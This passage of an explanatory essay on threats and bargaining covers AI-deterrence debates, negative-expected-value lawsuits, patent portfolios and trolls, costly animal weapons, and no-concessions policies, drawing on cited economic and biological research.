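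Preventive attacks could also escalate. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, so each side is safe as long as neither moves first. The AI version requires a state to attack first, possibly on the territory of a nuclear power and on uncertain evidence. Israel did not risk nuclear retaliation from Iraq or Syria when it raided them, because neither country had nuclear weapons.

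Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't require perfect information or exact limits. A state may indeed hold back even if it thinks a rival would probably, but not certainly, notice. But a rival that relies on rough evidence will make more mistakes, and after an attack it may have even less evidence, because a state that had lost a data centre to sabotage would have good reason to hide the next one.

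## Lawsuits that cost more than they can win, and how spending makes them credible

A government that has already paid for its troops may be willing to fight when it wasn't before, and legal costs already paid can have a similar effect on a plaintiff. Suppose a plaintiff has an even chance of winning 200 in court, so its expected award is 100, but a trial would cost each side 140. This is a negative-expected-value suit, one whose expected award is less than the plaintiff's cost of going to trial. The plaintiff would lose 40 on average at trial, so it is not obvious why the defendant would pay anything to settle.

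If the talks fail, the plaintiff will drop the suit rather than lose 40 at trial. Both fallbacks are therefore 0, and there is no surplus to split. It would be wrong to predict a settlement of 100 by taking the midpoint between −40 and the 240 that a trial would cost the defendant, including the award. Rasmusen (1996), in *Nuisance Suits*, calls this kind of reasoning a misconception.

The defendant's legal costs matter only if the plaintiff really would go to trial. In that case, as *Procedural Law and Economics* (2012) shows, splitting the costs that both sides save by settling gives

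settlement = expected award + ½(defendant's costs − plaintiff's costs)

A plaintiff with a credible threat can thus gain half of every extra dollar that a trial would cost the defendant.

### Costs that fall in stages

Bebchuk (1996) pointed out in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* that the parties to a lawsuit usually incur the costs over time. Suppose each side spends 70 on gathering evidence and then 70 on the trial, and they can negotiate before each stage.

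Once the plaintiff has spent 70 on evidence, it would go to trial, because it can spend another 70 to win 100. From that point, a trial would gain the plaintiff 30 and cost the defendant 170, so if they split the surplus evenly, they settle for 100. Before the evidence stage, the plaintiff can therefore expect to spend 70 and then receive 100, for a net gain of 30. The defendant can expect to spend 70 and then pay 100, for a total loss of 170. These are the same amounts as at the trial stage, so the two sides settle for 100 immediately, and the plaintiff receives its full expected award without paying for any litigation.

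The total cost matters little in this argument. If the two sides' costs are equal at every stage, the settlement is always 100, and the plaintiff will continue as long as no single stage costs it more than that. A suit that cost each side 900 in ten stages of 90 would bring in 100, while one that cost each side 140 in a single stage would bring in nothing. In a follow-up paper, *On Divisibility and Credibility* (1996), Bebchuk found that dividing the costs more finely may strengthen the plaintiff's position and can never weaken it.

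Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, object that the result depends on how the parties bargain. Bebchuk gave each side an even chance of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which produces an equal split on average. But if the defendant can always make a counter-offer, it can answer any demand just before the trial by offering 30. The plaintiff would get no more than that at trial, so it can't make the defendant pay more. It therefore won't spend 70 on evidence to get 30, and it drops the suit at the start. This argument applies the view that an outside option changes the price only if it is better than the current offer.

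Schwartz and Wickelgren argue that defendants can still gain from staged costs. Suppose a claim is worth 200, and the defendant could halve that with a defence that would cost each side 140. If the whole cost falls at once, the defendant would not pay 140 to save 100. If it falls in two stages of 70, the defendant would finish the defence once it had paid for the first stage. The plaintiff could then expect only 100 − 70 = 30 from continuing, so the defendant would offer 30. The plaintiff would have to spend 70 to get that offer, so it gives up a claim worth 200.

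The table compares the two views of bargaining when costs fall in two stages.

| | Defendant pays on a suit with an award of 100 | Defendant pays on a claim of 200 that it could halve |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal split of the surplus** | 100 | 100 |
| **Defendant can always counter-offer** | 0 | 0 |

The objection assumes that the defendant loses nothing while talks continue. That is doubtful if court deadlines keep running and both sides have to keep paying their lawyers. These costs would then affect the settlement, as the costs of a strike do. A company that can't raise money or find a buyer while a suit is pending also has reason to pay for a quick settlement.

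### Other ways to make the threat credible

A plaintiff may not need to spend much to get a settlement if the defendant has to spend money first. Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, consider a plaintiff with a 1% chance of winning $1,000. Filing the claim costs $25, and continuing to trial would cost the plaintiff another $100. If the defendant ignores the claim, it loses $1,000 by default. If it prepares a defence, the plaintiff will drop the suit, but the defence costs $200. The defendant would therefore rather pay a demand of, say, $180, even though it knows that the plaintiff would never go to trial.

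Sichelman (2008), in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, considers it unrealistic to assume that the defendant must pay all its costs before the plaintiff pays anything beyond the filing fee. If the defendant could force the plaintiff to drop the suit by spending only $20, the plaintiff would waste the $25 filing fee.

A plaintiff can deliberately make its threat credible by paying a lawyer in advance. In the example with a single trial costing each side 140, suppose the plaintiff pays just over 40 up front and can't get it back. Going to trial would then cost it slightly less than 100 more to win 100, so it would go. By the formula, the settlement is about 100 + ½(140 − 100) = 120, which leaves the plaintiff with 80 after the advance payment. Paying more in advance would raise the settlement by only half the extra, so the plaintiff should pay just enough to make its threat credible.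 On Schwartz and Wickelgren's view, the settlement rises by a dollar for every extra dollar paid in advance, so the plaintiff always has a net loss of 40.

Rasmusen notes that a company with salaried lawyers may have a similar advantage, but only if it has no other use for their time. Otherwise, taking them off other work is a cost of continuing the suit.

Contingent fees, which a client pays only if it receives money, can help or hurt the plaintiff. *Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement 2009) lists them among the arrangements that can produce a settlement. If the lawyer pays the legal costs in return for a third of any award or settlement, the client can expect about 67 from a trial and has no reason to drop the suit. But the lawyer would spend 140 to earn an average of 33. The threat is credible if the client can insist on a trial, but much less so if the lawyer can withdraw.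 Rasmusen thinks contingent fees discourage nuisance suits, because ambitious lawyers don't want cases that would pay them nothing.

A frequent plaintiff can also afford to lose money on one trial to protect its reputation. In the example, a loss of 40 is worthwhile if it convinces even one later defendant to pay 100. But this works only if later defendants hear about the trial and expect the plaintiff to behave the same way again.

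Defendants may also pay because they can't tell which plaintiffs are serious. *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (Bebchuk, 1987) described plaintiffs who sue hoping for a settlement but would not go to trial. If a defendant thinks there is a 20% chance that a plaintiff would proceed to a trial costing it 240, it would pay up to 48 to avoid the risk.

Finally, a suit that looks unprofitable at the start may become profitable as the plaintiff learns more. Suppose the plaintiff can spend 20 to find out whether it would win 200 or nothing, which are equally likely, and the trial would then cost another 120. If it learns that it would win, it goes to trial and gains 80 from doing so. Otherwise it drops the suit. On average it gains 40 − 20 = 20, while a plaintiff committed to going to trial would lose 40 on average.

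### When a lower demand weakens the threat

Nalebuff (1987), in *Credible Pretrial Negotiation*, showed that when the defendant knows more than the plaintiff about the likely result of a trial, the plaintiff can undermine its own threat by asking for too little. Defendants with the most to lose accept a demand, so a refusal suggests that the plaintiff would win less at trial.

Suppose the expected award is equally likely to be 200, 120 or 20, and only the defendant knows which. A trial would cost the plaintiff 60 and the defendant 40. The three kinds of defendant would therefore pay up to 240, 160 and 60 to avoid a trial. If the plaintiff demands 160 and the first two kinds accept, only a defendant with an expected award of 20 would refuse. The plaintiff would then drop the suit after a refusal, so the other two kinds have reason to refuse as well.

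If the plaintiff demands 240, only the defendant facing an award of 200 accepts. The expected award from the others is 70, more than the 60 the trial would cost, so the threat of trial is credible. The plaintiff gets about 87 on average. If it could promise to always go to trial after a refusal, it could demand 160 and get about 93.

The defendant also loses because the plaintiff cannot make this promise. Including legal costs, the three kinds of defendant pay an average of about 153 when the plaintiff demands 240, and 127 under the lower demand. This fits Nalebuff's finding that a defendant wants the plaintiff's threat to be credible.

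Real plaintiffs may not always drop a suit that would lose money at trial. Deck, Pecorino and Solomon (2022), in *Litigation with negative expected value suits*, tested a related model in the laboratory, with plaintiffs who knew more than defendants. Participants dropped such suits only about three quarters of the time. The possibility of these suits did not increase the number of disputes, although it was expected to disrupt settlement talks. If plaintiffs outside the laboratory behave similarly, an apparently empty threat may be somewhat credible even without the preparations described above.

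### Rules that weaken the threat

In the United States, each side normally pays its own legal costs. Rosenberg and Shavell found that making the loser pay both sides' costs would eliminate nuisance suits in their model. The defendant could spend $200 on a defence and recover it when the plaintiff dropped the suit, so it would have no reason to settle. But the rule would also make going to trial more attractive to plaintiffs who were likely to win. If the plaintiff's costs were $100 and the defendant's were $200, this would include any plaintiff with a better than two-thirds chance of winning.

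A defendant facing many similar claims can protect itself by spreading the cost of shared evidence across them. In another of Rosenberg and Shavell's examples, 1,000 plaintiffs bring related claims. Evidence useful against all the claims costs $20,000, and answering each claim costs a further $50. The defence therefore costs $70 per claim, so a plaintiff whose filing costs and time total more than $70 would not sue.

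Rosenberg and Shavell (2004), in *A Solution to the Problem of Nuisance Suits*, propose letting the defendant ask the court not to enforce any settlement. This would defeat the threat based on staged costs, because a plaintiff with no prospect of a settlement would have to spend 140 to win 100, and so would not sue. The defendant could instead just refuse to settle, but Sichelman points out that the plaintiff may not believe the refusal unless it is irrevocable.

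Once a plaintiff has prepaid enough to be willing to go to trial, blocking a settlement would cost the defendant 240, when it could have settled for about 120. The rule therefore protects the defendant only if the defendant can act before the plaintiff has prepaid that much, or if the plaintiff expects it to do so.

Sichelman's main objection to letting defendants bar settlement is that a suit can be justified even if it costs more than it can win. In one of his examples, a website steals a musician's songs and costs her $45,000 in profits. She is virtually certain to win, but a trial would cost each side $50,000. At present she could get a settlement close to her loss, because the website also wants to avoid the cost of a trial. If the website could bar settlement, she would never sue. The rule would also not deter a suit with a 0.5% chance of winning $1 billion and legal costs of $4 million,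 because the plaintiff would gladly take it to trial.

In *Solving the Nuisance-Value Settlement Problem*, Kozel and Rosenberg (2004) propose mandatory summary judgment, in which a judge reviews the merits of a claim or defence without a full trial. As Sichelman describes the plan, courts would not enforce a settlement reached before the parties had submitted the claim for this review. This would better distinguish weak claims from those that are merely expensive, but the musician would still have to pay for the review. We have little evidence of how common nuisance suits are, so it is hard to judge whether any of these reforms is worth its drawbacks.

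### Patent portfolios as threat capacity

Patents let companies acquire the ability to sue long before a dispute arises. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, and a single computer chip can use hundreds of patented inventions owned by different companies. A manufacturer that has already built an expensive factory is vulnerable to hold-up, because a patent owner might be able to shut down production.

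In *The Patent Paradox Revisited* (2001), Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis studied why American semiconductor firms began to patent much more in the mid-1980s, after the United States strengthened patent rights. Such firms had said in surveys that they did not rely heavily on patents to profit from their research. Using interviews and data on 95 firms from 1979 to 1995, Hall and Ziedonis found that firms with large investments in factories led the increase. Managers described patents as bargaining chips that could protect them from lawsuits and help them get better terms when exchanging licences with other companies.

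If only one of two rival firms has a patent portfolio, it can demand royalties from the other. If both do, their threats cancel out, like the matching purchases in the 100-unit example, and each firm has paid only for protection from the other's patents. Hall and Ziedonis call this a portfolio race. But some of the new patents had other uses, and stronger patent rights also helped specialised chip-design firms enter the industry.

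A patent portfolio offers little protection against a patent-assertion firm, which makes money by enforcing patents. The firm sells no products, so the target can't threaten it with a countersuit. Some of these firms send demands for payment to thousands of businesses. *A Theory of Pre-Litigation Settlement* (2018) models such demands, assuming that anyone can send one and decide afterwards whether to sue. A recipient that would lose 240 in court would pay up to 4.8 even if it thought only one sender in 50 was serious. Bluffing can therefore be profitable if the letters are cheap enough.

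*Patent Trolls* (Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, 2019) provides the best evidence on whom these firms sue. It uses a database of about 720 organisations that own patents but don't make products, and about 2,100 of their subsidiaries. These organisations tended to sue firms with a lot of cash, and were about as likely to do so whether the cash came from a business related to the alleged infringement or an unrelated one. They also seemed to favour firms less able to defend themselves. Cash was not a key factor in patent suits by companies that make products, such as IBM and Intel, or in other kinds of lawsuit.

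Any plaintiff would prefer a defendant who can pay, so an interest in cash doesn't by itself make a claim weak. But if patent-assertion firms chose targets mainly on the strength of their claims, it is hard to see why a defendant's cash would matter so much more to them than to other plaintiffs. The pattern suggests that they look for profitable settlements. It doesn't show how many of their suits would lose money at trial, and some weak patent claims have a positive expected value because the possible award is so large. *Empirical Evidence on the Behavior and Impact of Patent Trolls* (2015), by the same researchers, reports that large companies that collect patents were mainly responsible for the pattern, and small inventors were not.

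The harm from these suits may go beyond legal fees and settlements. Cohen and colleagues found that firms substantially reduced their innovative activity after settling with a patent-assertion firm or losing to one in court. They found no evidence that much of the money reached the original inventors, or that the suits encouraged innovation elsewhere in the industry.

Changes in American law have since weakened some of these threats. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled in *eBay v. MercExchange* that a patent owner who wins in court is not automatically entitled to stop the infringer's sales. In 2014 the Court made it easier for the winner of an exceptional patent case to recover legal fees, which moved patent law slightly closer to a loser-pays rule. Companies have also begun to limit the supply of patents to assertion firms. Members of the LOT Network, founded in 2014, agree that if one of them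 sells a patent that ends up with such a firm, the others automatically receive a licence. Members can still use their patents against each other, so the agreement does not end the original portfolio race.

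## Costly weapons in animal contests

Many animals acquire weapons before any dispute begins, as firms do when they collect patents. Male deer grow antlers, male beetles grow horns or long jaws, and male fiddler crabs grow one huge claw that in some species makes up half their body weight. Males use these weapons mainly against other males of their own species, in contests over females or places that females need. Many contests end without a full fight because one male leaves after seeing or touching the other's weapon.

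Animals inherit tendencies to grow weapons of a certain size and to fight or retreat in certain situations. If one tendency leads to more offspring than another, it becomes more common over the generations. Biologists call these tendencies strategies, although the animals do not plan them and need not understand them. A strategy's payoff is its effect on the expected number of offspring.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

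Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, asked which strategies would last. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can do better once the whole population follows it. Write E(J, I) for the payoff of strategy J against strategy I. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I)

or the two are equal and E(I, J) > E(J, J). In the second case, J does as well as I against the common strategy but worse when it meets another J.

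Suppose two equally strong males dispute a burrow. Winning it adds 10 to a male's payoff, and a serious injury subtracts 25. Each male either escalates or displays, and a male that displays retreats if the other escalates. If both display, each has an even chance of getting the burrow. If both escalate, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser is injured. The table gives the average payoff to the male in each row.

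| | Rival escalates | Rival displays |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalates** | −7.5 | 10 |
| **Displays** | 0 | 5 |

If every male displayed, a mutant that escalated would get 10 instead of 5, so escalation would spread. Displaying would spread if every male escalated, because a mutant that displayed would get 0 instead of −7.5. The stable strategy is to escalate with a probability equal to the value of winning divided by the loss from injury, which is 10/25, or 40%. Escalating and displaying then both yield 3 on average, less than the 5 each male would get if none escalated.

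When males can only display, the one that persists longer wins, in what biologists call a war of attrition. The stable strategy is to have a constant chance of giving up at each moment. On average, what the two males lose by displaying then adds up to the whole value of the prize. Male dung flies waiting for females at a cow pat leave in roughly this pattern, and Maynard Smith and Parker report that males that leave early have about the same mating success as those that leave late.

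### Contests between unequal rivals

Most rivals differ in strength, and the difference can settle the contest. Suppose the larger male would win a fight over the burrow 80% of the time. The smaller male would get an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 25 = −18 by fighting, so it does better to leave. It would fight only if an injury reduced its payoff by less than 2.5. If males can judge size accurately, the stable strategy is to escalate against a smaller rival and retreat from a larger one. Neither male is injured, and a male that is larger than its rival in half of its contests gets 5 on average.

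The difference that settles a contest need not involve strength. Males could also let whoever arrived first keep the resource. In theory, even a rule that the larger male retreats can be stable. If an injury meant a loss of 50 and small males always escalated, a larger male would get 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 by fighting one, so it would retreat. Maynard Smith and Parker thought such paradoxical strategies were unlikely in nature.

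Rivals may also discover who is stronger only during the contest. In another of their examples, two rams butt heads for a prize worth 10. Losing the first round subtracts 1 from a ram's payoff, and the penalty for losing doubles each round, up to 16 in the fifth. The table shows when a ram gives up under the stable strategy.

| Stronger ram's chance of winning each round | When a ram gives up |
|---|---|
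| 50% (equal rams) | 28% of rams after losing the first round, 72% after losing the fourth |
| 70–80% | After losing the third round |
| 85–90% | After losing the second round |
| 95–100% | After losing the first round |

The more reliably one round predicts the next, the sooner a losing ram leaves.

### Assessing a rival or outlasting it

A ram that leaves because it seems to be the weaker one is using mutual assessment. In a war of attrition, by contrast, each animal stays until it reaches its own limit, whoever its rival is, which biologists call self-assessment. Researchers can often tell the two apart from how long contests last. Under both, contests last longer when the loser is strong. Under mutual assessment, they are also shorter when the winner is strong, because the loser recognises the mismatch sooner. (A strong winner may also end a contest quickly by injuring its rival, so researchers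 look at how the fighting escalates as well.)

In *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) combined 80 measurements from 36 species. They expected animals that fight with weapons to assess their rivals, since these animals lose more in a hopeless fight. But in the 22 species that use weapons, contests lasted longer when losers were stronger, and the winner's strength had no consistent effect. On average, these animals seem to use self-assessment, which means they fight until they reach their own limits without judging the rival's strength. Of the measurements from the other 14 species, some fitted self-assessment, some fitted mutual assessment, in which animals compare their own strength with their rival's, and some fitted neither.

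One possible explanation is that some armed males have almost no chance to mate if they lose. In some fig wasps, for example, males compete for females inside a fig and often fight to the death, because losers rarely reproduce. Even so, males in some armed species assess each other's strength while they display, then try to outlast each other once they make contact.

### Why weapons grow

So far the males' weapons have been fixed. Parker's *Arms races in evolution* (1983) models how large they become. In this model, the better-armed animal wins without a significant fight, and each animal bears the burden of its own weapon whatever its opponent has.

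Suppose the prize is worth 10 and every male has a weapon that lowers its payoff by 2. Each male wins half of its contests, so its average payoff is 5 − 2 = 3. A mutant with a slightly larger weapon would always win and get almost 8, so larger weapons spread. Once weapons lower payoffs by more than 5, the average payoff is negative, and a mutant with no weapon does better even though it never wins. Small weapons can then spread and weapon size can increase again, so no weapon size is stable.

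Chance differences in growth can end this cycle. If food and disease also affect weapons, a male that invests slightly more than its rivals is only somewhat more likely to win. Suppose a male loses m²/20 by growing a weapon of size m, and each extra unit of size raises its chance of beating an average rival by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.5. An extra unit adds about m/10 to the loss, so the stable size is 5. Each male then loses 1.25 and ends up with 3.75. If luck mattered less and an extra unit added 8 points, the stable size would be 8 and each male would end up with only 1.8. If it added 12 points, the same calculation would give a loss of 7.2, more than the 5 a male can expect to win, so again no size would be stable.

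Two rival males with equally large weapons have the same chances of winning as two with equally small ones, as with guns in the guns-versus-butter model. Under the model, weapons should also be larger where fewer males control access to females. Emlen (2008), in *The Evolution of Animal Weapons*, cites a study of antelope, sheep and their relatives that fits this prediction. Weapons were larger in species where males competed more intensely for mates.

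### Where weapons evolve and disappear

In almost all the armed species that Emlen reviewed, males defend a resource that females need and one male can guard, such as a burrow or a patch of sap on a tree. *Extreme animal weapons* (2015) adds that the largest weapons tend to evolve where males face rivals one at a time, as beetles do in tunnels, rather than in open scrambles where several rivals can arrive at once.

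A few cases suggest that animal weapons can shrink when a change in where or how males fight makes them less useful. Some of the best evidence comes from dung beetles. In a comparison of 45 genera, Emlen and a colleague found that large horns had evolved only in lineages that dig tunnels. Two lineages that later lost their horns had both given up tunnelling, and their males now fight above ground while rolling balls of dung away. The stag beetle *Perisognathus angularis* has smaller jaws than its relatives and appears to have moved its fights from sap patches on tree trunks to the insides of hollow trees.

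### How much weapons help

*The hidden links between animal weapons, fighting style, and their effect on contest success* (Palaoro and Cardoso Peixoto, 2022) combined 107 comparisons of winners and losers from 49 studies of 52 species. The gap between winners' and losers' weapons was larger in species that push or lift their rivals than in those that strike, pierce, pull or squeeze them. Measures of weapon size, such as length, also differed more between winners and losers than measures of weapon performance did. But researchers had measured performance mainly in crustaceans, lizards and snakes, so this may not be true of other animals. Armed animals almost always displayed before making contact.

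The meta-analysis measured differences between winners and losers, not how often the better-armed male won. In one species of frog-legged beetle, males with larger weapons won 69% of contests, according to *Overcoming mechanical adversity in extreme hindleg weapons*. Contests also escalated less when the males' weapons differed more in size.

Males with large weapons usually have large bodies too. Morales, Palaoro and Peixoto (2025), in *Simulating contests to determine the relative importance of correlated traits*, warn that the effects of such traits can be hard or even impossible to separate. *Male Weaponry in a Fighting Cricket* reduced this problem by pairing males of similar body mass. The better-armed cricket won 27 of 39 fights (69%). Larger weapons help, but they don't bring the certain victory that the simplest arms-race model assumes.

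### Costs and honest signals

A weapon can settle a contest without a fight only if its size is a fairly reliable guide to its owner's strength. Biologists call a signal this reliable "honest." Large weapons can make differences between males easier to see. Adult male elk differ at most twofold in body size, but their antlers can differ more than 30-fold, Emlen told Scientific American in *The Weapons of Sexual Rivalry*.

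One explanation for honesty is that only a male in good condition can spare the resources to grow a large weapon. Antlers grow by 1 to 4 cm a day, and *Characteristics of Large Antlers Reveal Key Features to Reach Full Genetic Potential* reports that young deer can put 6% to 23% of their skeletal weight into them.

Experiments on insects measure the cost more directly. Male leaf-footed cactus bugs fight with enlarged hind legs, which they cannot regrow after dropping them. Boothroyd, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Loss of Paired Weapons Leads to Larger Testes and a Lighter Load*, made young males drop one or both hind legs before the legs had fully grown. On average, males that lost one leg grew testes 9.2% heavier than those of intact males, and males that lost both grew testes 21.1% heavier. Growing a weapon therefore seems to take resources away from producing sperm.

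Weapons can also take a lot of energy to maintain. *Drop your weapons!* (2018) describes an experiment by Ummat Somjee and colleagues in which losing one hind leg reduced resting metabolic rate by 23.5% in male bugs and 7.9% in females. Muscle may explain why some weapons use more energy than others. *Muscle mass drives cost in sexually selected arthropod weapons* found that in seven arthropod species, animals with relatively large weapon muscles had disproportionately high resting metabolic rates.

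Some large weapons, however, place little burden on the animals that carry them. *No association between metabolic rate and an exaggerated sexually selected trait* found no link between weapon size and resting metabolic rate in the beetle *Gnatocerus cornutus*. McCullough and Emlen (2013), in *Evaluating the costs of a sexually selected weapon*, describe rhinoceros beetles as having big horns "at a small price". They argue that such a weapon can still be an honest signal if cheating is risky enough, because rivals often test weapons in combat. A weak male with a large horn would attract fights it could not win.

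Lane and McCullough (2025) point out in *Prevalence of weapon damage* that researchers know less about the costs of using weapons. In giant mesquite bugs, injuries from fights raise metabolic rate and impair flight, but *Fighting-related injuries do not affect mate choice in the giant mesquite bug* found that females do not avoid injured males.

### Bluffing with weak claws

If males retreat from rivals that look stronger, a male can gain by looking stronger than it is. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that a feature that makes an animal look larger at little loss of fitness, such as a mane, will spread if rivals can't detect the bluff. It may persist even if they could evolve to detect it. A male that sees through the bluff can beat weaker rivals that only look as large as it does. But it also gets into fights with equally strong rivals that still rely on appearances and expect it to retreat.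 If the two situations are equally common, the ability to detect bluffs spreads only if an injury reduces fitness by less than twice the amount that winning adds.

Fiddler crabs are one of the clearest examples of bluffing. A male that loses its large claw can grow another of similar size, but the new claw has less muscle and poorer leverage. Other crabs can't tell by sight which claws are regrown. *Building a dishonest signal* reports that 10% to 45% of the males in a population have regrown claws.

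The bluff works less well once a fight begins. Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, studied fights over burrows in northern Australia. Against intruders with original claws, burrow owners with original claws won 92 of 98 fights, while owners with regrown claws won only 24 of 34. Intruders with regrown claws did no worse than other intruders, perhaps because intruders can choose which burrows to contest.

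Muramatsu and Koga, in *Fighting with an unreliable weapon*, recorded 138 fights in a Japanese fiddler crab. Males with regrown claws won 41.7% of their fights against males with original claws. This figure probably overstates how effective regrown claws are, because males with them tended to fight smaller rivals and usually gave up if a fight escalated. They also tended to fight rivals whose large claw was on the opposite side, which makes it harder to lock claws. Males with original claws often persisted against rivals that looked stronger, and won 42.9% of their fights against males with longer, regrown claws. This persistence limits what a male can gain by bluffing with a regrown claw, even though crabs can't identify a bluffer in advance.

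### How far the comparison with bargaining goes

Weapons in these contests, like arms in the bargaining models, can determine who gets a resource without a fight, and males can all end up worse off if they all invest in them. But the contestants rarely divide the resource, so a smaller beetle that retreats from a burrow gets none of it, whereas a weaker state that settles still gets part of the surplus.

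Animals also can't make contracts. Stags might all do better with smaller antlers, but a mutation for them doesn't spread just because every stag would benefit if all had it. The dung beetles that lost their horns did so without any agreement.

An animal's behaviour also isn't a deliberate policy. Reaney (2008) suggests that a fiddler crab with a regrown claw is making the "best of a bad job", since it probably can't grow an exact copy of the original. A government can dismiss a threat as not credible if its rival would have no reason to carry it out. But an inherited tendency to escalate doesn't depend on such a calculation, and it can persist even if some fights are disastrous, as long as males with that tendency leave enough offspring on average.

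The size of an animal's weapon is an imperfect measure of how much the animal gains by deterring rivals. Female fiddler crabs, earwigs and stalk-eyed flies prefer males with large weapons, so a large weapon can help a male have more offspring even if it never makes a rival retreat.

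## Policies of refusing to concede, and whether they deter investment in threats

A no-concessions policy is a commitment, made in advance, not to pay or yield when threatened. Unlike a stag facing rivals, a government can announce such a commitment, for example by telling kidnappers that it will never pay. Like a rule for dividing gains that ignores threats, the policy is meant to make threat capacity worthless, so that nobody has a reason to invest in it.

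Whether it succeeds depends on how often the investor in threats expects targets to give in. Suppose threat capacity costs k = 10, the investor demands x = 100, and carrying out the threat after a refusal costs the investor t = 5. If targets concede with probability p, the investor can expect px − (1 − p)t − k. This is positive if

p > (k + t)/(x + t)

The right-hand side is the break-even concession rate. In this example it is 15/105, or one in seven (about 14%), so a target that concedes one time in six still attracts threats. The table shows how the rate changes when one feature of the example changes.

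| Situation | Break-even concession rate |
|---|---|
| Original example | 14% |
| The same capacity can threaten ten targets | 6% |
| Half of all attacks fail before the investor can make a demand | 24% |
| Carrying out the threat costs the investor 500 | 85% |
| Carrying out the threat gains the investor 10 | 0% |

When one capacity can be used against many targets, a single target's refusal may do little to deter investment. If nine of the ten targets always refuse and one always pays, the investor still makes 100 − 45 − 10 = 45. An investor that knows which target will pay can leave the others alone and make 90.

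### Why a pledge to refuse is hard to keep

Suppose a government would lose 100 by paying a ransom and 300 if the hostage died. If kidnappers believe the government will refuse to pay, they take no hostages and it loses nothing. But once they hold a hostage, the government does better to pay. Economists call a pledge to refuse time-inconsistent for this reason, and the aquarium's promise of a better price had the same weakness. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up its freedom to concede.

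Kidnappers have a similar problem, since killing a hostage usually gains them nothing once the family has refused. The economist Reinhard Selten addressed this in a 1970s model by assuming that a kidnapper might kill irrationally, and that the risk grows as the family's offer falls further below the demand. Suppose the risk is 50% if the family offers nothing and falls steadily to zero as the offer rises to the full demand. Ignoring the chance of an arrest, a family that values the hostage's life at 300 would pay a demand of 100 in full, because offering 50 would leave a 25% risk of death and an average loss of 112.5. The kidnapper can therefore collect a ransom even though a calculating kidnapper would never carry out the threat.

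In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit to refusing terrorists' demands. In their model, the government first spends money on security, which makes attacks more likely to fail, and terrorists then decide whether to attack. The government doesn't know in advance how damaging a refusal will be, because that depends on whom the terrorists capture.

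In the example, suppose the government would lose 300 if an important hostage died and 50 if any other hostage died, and that one hostage in five is important. The government keeps its pledge four times out of five, but kidnapping is still profitable because it concedes the other 20% of the time. If the government also lost more than 200 from each concession because it encouraged later kidnappings, it would refuse every time.

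Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, list four conditions for a government's pledge not to concede to work in Lapan and Sandler's model. Terrorists must believe the pledge, the government must know what refusing will cost, terrorists must gain only from concessions, and security must be good enough to make attacks fail. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these holds in practice. In 1985–86, for example, the Reagan administration traded arms for American hostages despite its policy. They suggest that only something like a constitutional amendment or a costly punishment could stop a government from breaking its pledge.

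### Conceding just rarely enough

A target can deter threats without always refusing them, as long as it concedes just rarely enough that threatening leaves the other side slightly worse off on average. Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* develops this idea from a proposal by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose one player proposes how to divide 10 dollars, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. A responder who considers 5 fair but is offered 4 accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than the 5 that a fair offer would bring, so they gain nothing by offering less, and the two still usually reach a deal.

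Samin also applies the method to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, each driver gets −100 if they crash, and a fair arrangement would give each 2. If a rival commits to going straight, the other driver can swerve 97% of the time. The rival then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 from cooperating.

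The method works well in Chicken because a crash is so bad for the driver making the threat. It would save few hostages in the original example, where the government would still have to refuse more than six times out of seven. The target also has to know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If the target knows nothing about this, Samin recommends always refusing.

The target must also randomize only once for each demand. If it has a 14% chance of conceding each time the threatener repeats the demand, the probability that it will have conceded by the fifth attempt is more than half. A government that has drawn "refuse" is also still as tempted to concede as it was before the draw.

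One reader of Samin's post objected that threateners can commit too. A target's policy deters only threateners who take it into account, and a threatener has the same reason to ignore the policy as the target has to ignore the threat. If both hold firm, the threatener carries out the threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes another approach, which is to give an agent a surrogate goal so that threats are aimed at something its principal does not care about.

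### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

A party that refuses everything resembling a threat will lose good deals. Another reader of Samin's post gave the example of a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The bank would repossess the house to recover its money even if it had no hope of influencing the owner, so refusing to pay won't make it stop. On this view, a demand is a threat only if carrying out the threatened action would leave the threatener worse off than if it had never made the demand.

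The test is harder to apply when a party has invested specifically to pass it. The aquarium's supplier bought its tools only for leverage, but once it has them, it would prefer an outside sale to a low price from the aquarium. If the aquarium treats this as extortion and refuses to pay more, it loses a unit it wants.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from bargaining by its consequences, observing that giving in to extortion encourages others to practise it, while successful bargaining does not encourage them to harm you. This helps in deciding which demands to resist, but paying the supplier more does encourage other suppliers to waste money on tools.

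A terrorist group that gains enough publicity from killing hostages also passes the test, although nobody would call its demands hard bargaining. This is the case in the last row of the table, where refusal does not deter. The distinction is therefore more useful for predicting which threats a no-concessions policy can prevent than for identifying which threats are wrong.

### Evidence from kidnappings

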